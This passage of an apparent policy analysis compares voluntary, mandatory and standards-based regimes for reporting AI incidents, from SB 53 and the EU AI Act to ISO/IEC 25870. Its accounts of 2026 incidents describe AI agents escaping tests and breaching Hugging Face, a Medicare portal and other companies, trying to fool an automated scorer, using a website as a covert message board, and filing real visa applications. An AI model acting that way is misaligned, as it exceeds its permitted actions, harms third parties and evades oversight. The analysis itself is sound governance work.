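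Accascina holds that SAFE could commit to inclusion with one sentence now, and that doing so later would take much more. The 1998 documents suggest that a sentence is not enough. NTIA made representation one of its four principles, asked for a board from around the world and devoted pages to fair procedure. In July 1999 the Department of Commerce (1999) was still telling a congressional committee that it wanted a body that "protects against capture by a self-interested faction". But outsiders had no way to make ICANN honor any of this, and the government could postpone its own departure. SAFE's drafters could learn more from ICANN's 2016 bylaws than from the 1998 principles. They could write down who may challenge a definition, who decides the challenge, and when the founding companies will give up any special role they have.

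### Requests for comments, then and now

SAFE's drafters published it as a request for comments (RFC), a name internet engineers have used since 1969. Researchers on ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, circulated their ideas in RFCs, and Postel, then a graduate student, kept the list. The series now contains the standards the internet runs on, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of volunteers, produces most of them.

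An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post. *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026), a draft posted in July, proposes an AI safety declaration for internet domains. It is an individual submission with no standing in the IETF, and it expires after six months. To become a standard, a draft normally needs a working group to adopt it. The group's members argue over the text on a public mailing list until the chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. The whole IETF then gets a last chance to comment, and a steering group reviews the result. Anyone who thinks the process went wrong can appeal. An editor then publishes the text as an RFC with a permanent number. Nobody edits it after that, though a later RFC can replace it. Many RFCs are informational or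 experimental and never become standards, and the highest grade of standard also requires separate implementations that work together.

SAFE's RFC came at the beginning of the process, whereas an IETF RFC comes near the end. SAFE's text is closer to an Internet-Draft, or to the request for comments that the Commerce Department issued in July 1997, before the government had a plan. As at the IETF, anyone can propose an edit, but when the Linux Foundation announced the draft, it did not explain who would accept or refuse edits or how someone could appeal. Such procedures are harder to copy than openness to comments, and they are part of the reason the IETF's standards have authority, because they let people who lost an argument see how they lost it.

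In 1998, NTIA sorted the comments on the Green Paper under thirteen headings, summarised the arguments under each, and explained what it would change or why it would not. SAFE's drafters could do the same in a few weeks, and a public body without a veto would then at least be assured of a reasoned answer. They could also borrow the engineers' test of separate implementations by having two companies independently write up the same incident in SAFE's format. If the records did not match, the drafters would know which definitions were too vague before the pilot made them hard to change.

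Consultation slows things down, but the precedent is less discouraging than the 2016 date suggests. Eleven months passed between the Commerce Department's first call for comments and the White Paper, and more than a thousand comments came in during that time. The sixteen years after 2000 were spent on a dispute over power, which more consultation at the start might have eased but probably would not have settled.

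### A naming system and a reporting exchange

ICANN matters because there can only be one root. NTIA explained that if two bodies ran competing roots, both could issue the same name, and a message might not reach the address its sender intended. A few rival registries existed by the late 1990s, but only a fraction of users could see their names. Anyone who wanted a name that worked everywhere had to accept the main system's rules, and so had a strong claim to a say in them.

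Companies can ignore SAFE, as OpenAI and Anthropic may well do, or use something else. According to undated slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, about 23 entities are involved in AI incident reporting. If two exchanges record the same incident, the only harm is duplicated work, and researchers can merge the records if the formats are compatible. On this view, SAFE needs less legitimacy than ICANN did, because people who dislike its definitions can write their own.

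But an exchange's definitions can spread beyond its members. If a regulator copies SAFE's list of reportable events into guidance, or a legislature copies it into a statute, it will apply to companies that never joined and to countries that had no part in the drafting. Those companies will no longer be able to go elsewhere, and the comparison with ICANN will hold after all. The case for public participation is therefore strongest for the definitions and data formats, which others are likely to copy, and weaker for the daily running of the exchange. Accascina's requests are mostly consistent with this distinction.

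The alliance has a selfish reason to let public institutions take part. In the Green Paper, NTIA warned that under US law a standards body risks antitrust liability if an economically interested party dominates it, or if a few leading competitors set standards in secret. SAFE's drafters include companies that compete with one another, and its reports would be confidential. Drafting in public already reduces the risk, and having outsiders help write the definitions would reduce it further.

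### International bodies that could take part now

Accascina names several candidates besides the OECD, which is already working on a common format for reports. The UN General Assembly created two of them in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of forty experts who assess the evidence on risks and benefits. Neither can compel a company to report anything, and the panel's reports are not supposed to prescribe policy. The panel would still have good use for SAFE's findings, since it has to describe how AI systems fail and has no incident records of its own. The dialogue could introduce SAFE's definitions to countries with no member companies, but it is only a place for discussion, much like the Internet Governance Forum.

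The ITU has nearly every country as a member and long experience writing technical standards. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary until a country puts them into its own law. Accascina would use the ITU mainly to spread lessons beyond the founding members. That role seems right, because companies that remember the long fight over internet names may be wary of giving the ITU a larger one.

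Governments have also begun to discuss AI incidents more directly. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, reports that its 2025 Athens Roundtable held closed sessions on the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. In an emergency, one government could use such a channel to explain, for instance, that an agent attacking the other's networks has escaped and is not a weapon. But the channel depends on both governments continuing to answer, and it would do little to help a developer elsewhere learn how the agent got out.

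Britain's proposal is the broadest. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact on November 30, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree to it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". One would have developers be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", and another would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks.

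The word "quick" leaves nearly everything open, because the compact has no deadline, threshold or recipient for reports yet. In contrast, the Prime Minister's Office describes in the same announcement a British bill that would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, with fines for companies that cut corners. G20 texts tend to stay vague because every member has to agree to them. In 2023 the leaders promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave every member full marks for keeping that promise, but the marks reflect how little the promise required more than what members did.

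Still, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If these include a definition of a reportable incident, SAFE's drafters could compare the wording with their own and adopt parts of it without waiting for a G20 agreement.

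## The case for reporting required by law

Developers who accepted Britain's proposed compact would promise to report incidents quickly, but each would still decide which of its failures counted as incidents. People who want the law to come first argue that a company should not choose whether a victim or a regulator hears about its mistakes, and that a better voluntary text cannot fix this because the companies with the most to hide can decline to sign it. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require reports of the most serious AI incidents. Two of those laws, California's and the EU's, were in force during the incidents of 2026, but neither clearly covered most of them. Supporters of mandatory reporting see this as a reason to widen the laws.

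### How the incidents of 2026 came out

According to GovAI, the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies, and the firms that rogue agents had breached. GovAI does not list mandatory reports among these sources, although several jurisdictions already required them.

The companies varied a good deal in how quickly they disclosed incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two of the slower disclosures. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly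 two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Some incidents became public only because outsiders looked for them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

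That same month, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting "misalignment", its term for models taking unexpected actions, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company's framework can be stricter than the law, but the company can rewrite it at any time, and outsiders cannot tell what the company left out.

Some evidence from the same year supports voluntary reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported this to the government, though no federal law clearly required it to. A company that already discloses this much would lose little under a legal duty,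 which would mostly affect companies that prefer to wait until a journalist contacts them.

Existing criminal law is not enough either. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify that person.

### What GovAI and CSET propose

GovAI's brief asks policymakers to change the reporting laws in seven ways:

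1. Make near misses reportable as well as incidents.
2. Cover what models do during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to trace an agent reliably to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

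Several of these would have changed the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood Research could examine, which a legally required investigation would presumably not have allowed. With better tracing, Hugging Face would have known several days earlier whose agent it was fighting. In its draft, SAFE already asks its members to report near misses and preserve evidence, so a legislature could adopt the draft's list of records almost unchanged. OpenAI would then have to keep those records too.

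CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, made an older and broader proposal in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which combines three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report others under published guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple channel of their own. All reports would go to a body independent of the company concerned. A national framework would set minimum data requirements, which agencies could adapt to their sectors. A new agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, as transport safety boards do.

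CSET based its case for mandatory reporting on a comparison with other industries. It found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, and that the US government had moved from voluntary cybersecurity standards towards mandates. The medical evidence is more mixed than this suggests, because the Institute of Medicine's committee also found inconsistent data in mandatory state programmes. Common formats and money for analysis may matter more than compulsion. Still, an advantage of CSET's three channels is that investigators can learn of an incident even if the company responsible doesn't report it.

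Until 2026, proposals for mandatory reporting tended to assume the product was already in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommended reporting to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI to nuclear power and aviation as a risk to national security, and it also limits its legally mandated regime to the period after deployment. A law with that limit would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. GovAI's second recommendation, probably the most important of its seven, addresses this gap.

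### What the existing laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The penalties and deadlines below for those two states come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties.

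| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nearly the same events, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
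| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Nearly the same events | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 3% of yearly sales | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

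In California, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It counts as large if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
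- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

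Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt.

The developer files a short report giving the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review it and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public cannot obtain it through a records request, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive a version without whatever the company calls a trade secret. Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalties section mentions only large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

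New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only confirmed incidents. In the final law, lawmakers secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report even when a company only reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal investigation. IRMI notes that only the attorney general can sue a company that violates the law.

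Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit for large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could notice incidents that a company had failed to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Within ten months, three states had adopted nearly the same definition of a reportable event, which supports Gabriel Accascina's worry that the first usable definition tends to spread, whoever wrote it.

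SB 53 is also a precedent for turning voluntary practice into law. California's legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. The law made the frameworks compulsory for large developers. A framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a large developer wrote SAFE's deadlines into its framework, it could be fined up to $1 million for missing one. The developer could later remove the deadlines, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

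California law could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable without any action by Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rules, but if it does so and fails to comply, it breaks state law.

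### The European code of practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for California's reporting duty. The model's provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, reports go to national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties.

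Both duties define a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The third category could include a discriminatory hiring tool, which neither SAFE's list nor the state laws cover.

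The Act does not define "without undue delay" for general-purpose models, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025, sets time limits. The Act had required the AI Office to encourage such codes. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission and the member states then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to comply with the Act.

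A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to report serious incidents involving its model. After learning of the model's involvement, it has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

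In return, a signatory can point to the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A company that does not sign has to convince the AI Office in some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, because the Act reserves that for formal European standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

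The code is the best example so far of the approach favoured by supporters of legally required reporting. Legislators imposed a general duty, and experts then wrote the details into a voluntary text, with the industry taking part. Companies had a reason to sign because the duty would apply to them whether they signed or not. SAFE started with the details, and no law gives OpenAI or Anthropic a similar reason to join.

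The code's list of incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches, the kind of incident that dominated 2026, but the Act's definition does not mention them. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. The code's five-day deadline for reporting these breaches may therefore depend on little more than the signatories' promise to meet it.

### The Hugging Face incident under the laws in force

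California's officials held that the break-in fell below the state's threshold, and most of the definition supports them. Nobody was killed or injured, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. The category for deceptive models is more debatable. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But the deception would also have to target the developer's controls or monitoring and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't specify how to measure that risk, and the developer makes the first judgement.

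OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the listed harms. They add that the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training firm's website, argues that the report may not have been required.

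OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Both seem less serious than the Hugging Face break-in. But other developers would want to hear about an event like RubyGems, and under the present definition OpenAI can defend not reporting it.

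Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

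As of December 6, the Commission had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing them. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, which would be an obstacle to an investigation. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so several lawyers think the Act does not apply to the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test counts as real-world testing once it reaches another company's servers. That argument seems weak, because the drafters evidently had planned trials in mind. Stanciuc's account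 describes a different theory, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission relies on that theory, it could fine both companies without deciding whether OpenAI was required to report.

### The federal route in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI incidents. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that they had found no federal statute that clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The White House has relied on agreements and public pressure. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, and committed to four layers of controls and audits.

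In early October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and several other episodes, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Hoefer reports that the task force first formally met a few days later and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force had no reporting statute to enforce, even though its demand for disclosure sounded like an order.

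The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer describes its central idea, the "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Events caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions do not qualify. The agencies also define a near miss and ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

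The Hugging Face break-in almost certainly meets this definition, and the visa applications probably do as well. The federal agencies have therefore described the incidents of 2026 better than any state legislature did, but companies are free to ignore their guidance. California could give the guidance some force by designating it as equivalent to SB 53, if the guidance's reporting requirements turn out to be strict enough.

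The administration has kept adding to the voluntary scheme, but none of the additions legally obliges a company to report an incident. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the software vendor Emergent's news page, reports that in November the task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. On December 3, the White House announced that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

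The federal government could also weaken binding state laws. Axios noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted state laws before creating a federal duty to report, American developers could again choose whether to report incidents.

### Narrow definitions

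The strongest objection to requiring reports by law is that the laws passed so far have covered very few incidents. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the threshold in the state laws. This is partly because of politics. Definitions narrow as a bill moves towards a governor's signature, as they did in New York, and the companies with the most at stake have the resources to take part in every round of revision.

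People who want mandatory reporting reply that legislatures can amend a definition. California requires a yearly review in which the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. But the review doesn't have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what they have to report and was the bigger problem in 2026.

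*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, argues that a duty limited to frontier models misses the risks from open models and agents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. California encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them. A law that did would reach thousands of businesses, many of which would not know what their agents had done, so the public channel in CSET's proposal seems a better way to learn about these cases.

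### Defensive reporting

Fear of punishment can make a company's reports less candid, and Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors, as well as regulators, could use them against the company. California's form adds to this problem by requiring the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In a borderline case, a company that files the report concedes that the event qualifies, which its lawyers would want to contest.

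SB 53 reduces the risk to companies that report. It penalises them for failing to report or making misleading statements, not for having an incident, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. It also makes staying silent riskier for companies by protecting employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a catastrophic danger. None of this stops people harmed by an incident from suing. GovAI accepts that mandatory reporting has this problem, so it wants to test safe harbours alongside a wider duty to report.

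Companies can also report too much as a defensive measure, so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding something. If Hennis is right, OpenAI did this when it reported to the AI Office. Unnecessary reports do little harm when a few developers send a few a year. They would become a burden if the duty covered near misses and every company filed whatever its lawyers were unsure about.

### Who would read the reports

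A legal duty to report achieves little if the agency that receives the reports cannot learn from them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each report and send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year, but does not give it power to investigate. The medical programmes that the Institute of Medicine studied were set up similarly, and most never looked for trends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). An emergency agency is the right recipient for a report that an AI agent is currently attacking a hospital, but less obviously so for a puzzling log from a test environment.

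New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services with power to write rules, while Illinois will leave part of the checking to private auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, names how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls for the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the study's contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which is encouraging, though one specialist cannot do the work of a whole department.

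Europe has had the only real test so far. The AI Office had enough expertise to see that the companies' documents were inadequate and to ask for better ones. But by early December, nearly five months after the break-in, it had not opened a formal investigation. METR and Redwood had published their findings after about six weeks. Most countries are further behind. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

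A narrow definition of a reportable incident suits a small office, which can study each report closely if it receives only three a year. If legislators followed GovAI and added near misses and internal testing, the same office would need engineers who can read an agent's logs, and it would compete for them with the companies it oversees. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may cover almost no incidents if developers have read the reporting threshold as the state's officials do.

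## The case for a formal international standard first

California's emergency agency and the EU's AI Office take reports in different forms, even for the same event. People who want a formal standard first would fix this before arguing about who has to report. They would agree on a standard list of what a report contains, have a recognised standards body adopt it, and let each country decide who must report, about which events and by when.

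The fullest short statement of this view is *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, a proposal that BSI, Britain's national standards body, put out for comment. It argues that without an international standard, countries will write incompatible reporting rules, and that aligning these later would be harder than agreeing now.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) checked the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository for 26 fields they think a database needs. Only five were in both: an identifier, a title, a date, the developer and the deployer. Neither had a field for an incident's severity or cause, so anyone who wants to know whether severe incidents are becoming more common has to read the entries one by one.

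### From a definition to 29 fields

The OECD held workshops on a first definition of an AI incident in July and August 2022 and set up an expert group in January 2023. It published its definitions in May 2024, by which time the group was also working on a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the form in full.

The drafters started from the AI Incident Database and three OECD resources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal for product recalls, and a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Together these had 88 fields. The drafters kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four resources and added 19 that they considered essential. Seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory.

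| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; who developed or deployed it |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone misused the system |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles |
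| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | The system's task; its highest level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

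The date, the developer and the name of the system are all optional, which makes sense for a form that anyone can fill out. Hugging Face, for example, could have filed a valid report on July 16, when it still did not know whose agent had broken in. Developers normally know all three, so there is less reason to make these fields optional for them, but Perset and colleagues let whoever runs a reporting scheme make more fields mandatory.

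The expert group discussed drafts at four meetings in 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that works through the OECD, approved the text on December 13, and the OECD published it in early 2025. The group's co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and a Slovenian research institute. Perset and colleagues thank contributors from India, Brazil, Mexico and Japan, and from IBM and Microsoft, but name nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three companies also stayed out of the alliance that wrote SAFE, so the developers whose models caused the best-known incidents of 2026 contributed little to either of the two main drafts.

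The framework has no legal force. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it, and they plan to open the OECD's monitor to reports from the public in the same format.

### The ISO/IEC project

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. In spring 2025 the OECD presented its framework to the committee and asked for an international standard based on it, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a talk at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The speaker, Michael Garris of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, is the project's editor. The committee registered the project in July 2025, as ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25870* records, and gave it to its working group on foundational standards.

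By May 2026 the 29 fields had become 36, in five categories instead of eight. Garris's group had compared the OECD's list with the records people already file about software flaws, medical devices and unsafe consumer products, and with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The group wants the new list to stay compatible with the OECD's. It also rewrote the text using the terms of ISO's existing standards on AI risk.

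The definition of an incident changed more. The working draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", and a note adds that this includes near misses. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so the standard would add a disagreement between the two bodies that wrote it, even though it is meant to end confusion between countries.

The draft does not specify who must report, to whom, or which events require a report, nor does it say who should run a reporting system or how. SAFE's drafters and the legislatures disagree on most of these questions. Because the draft omits them, the committee can finish without settling them, but the finished standard will not cause anyone to file a report.

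The OECD gave up control when it handed over the text. National standards bodies now vote on it, with one vote per country, and experts they nominate draft it. The OECD can comment but not vote. Its own version is still available under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

ISO listed the project in June 2026 at stage 20.00, its code for newly registered work, with a working draft prepared. Three steps normally remain before publication:

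1. A committee draft, on which the national bodies comment until they reach consensus.
2. A draft international standard, which goes to a ballot of about twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
3. A final draft, with a further vote of about eight weeks. ISO can skip this step if the previous ballot led to no technical changes.

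Garris gives October 19, 2027 as the target date. The same committee registered a related standard on how AI systems log events, ISO/IEC 24970, in March 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970*. That standard reached the second of these steps about twenty months later, in November 2025. At that pace, the incident standard would reach the same step in March 2027, leaving seven months for two votes and the revisions between them. The target is achievable if nobody has a serious objection.

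### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure became law

Security researchers have already turned an informal reporting practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, into a formal standard and then into law. Under this practice, someone who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes it after an agreed period.

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws and passed them to vendors. Researchers complained that vendors then did nothing for months, and from 1993 many of them published flaws in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Vendors replied that this gave attackers instructions. In October 2000 the center adopted a compromise under which it would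 publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix, with exceptions for unusual cases. The policy had no legal force, but vendors now knew roughly how long they had before a flaw became public.

In 2002, the researchers Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal tried to turn norms for disclosing software vulnerabilities into an internet standard. They posted an Internet-Draft but withdrew it after IETF participants objected that the organisation wrote technical protocols, not rules for how people should behave. ISO and the IEC published a standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, in 2014 and a second edition in 2018.

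That standard kept the private report, the vendor's acknowledgement, the coordination between affected vendors and the published advisory, but dropped the fixed deadline. It gives guidance to vendors, whereas the center's policy had also served researchers who wanted a flaw published. Control of the text had moved from a coordinator that dealt with both sides to a committee to which large vendors could afford to send staff. Researchers still had leverage because they did not need ISO's permission to publish. From 2014, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, gave vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw.

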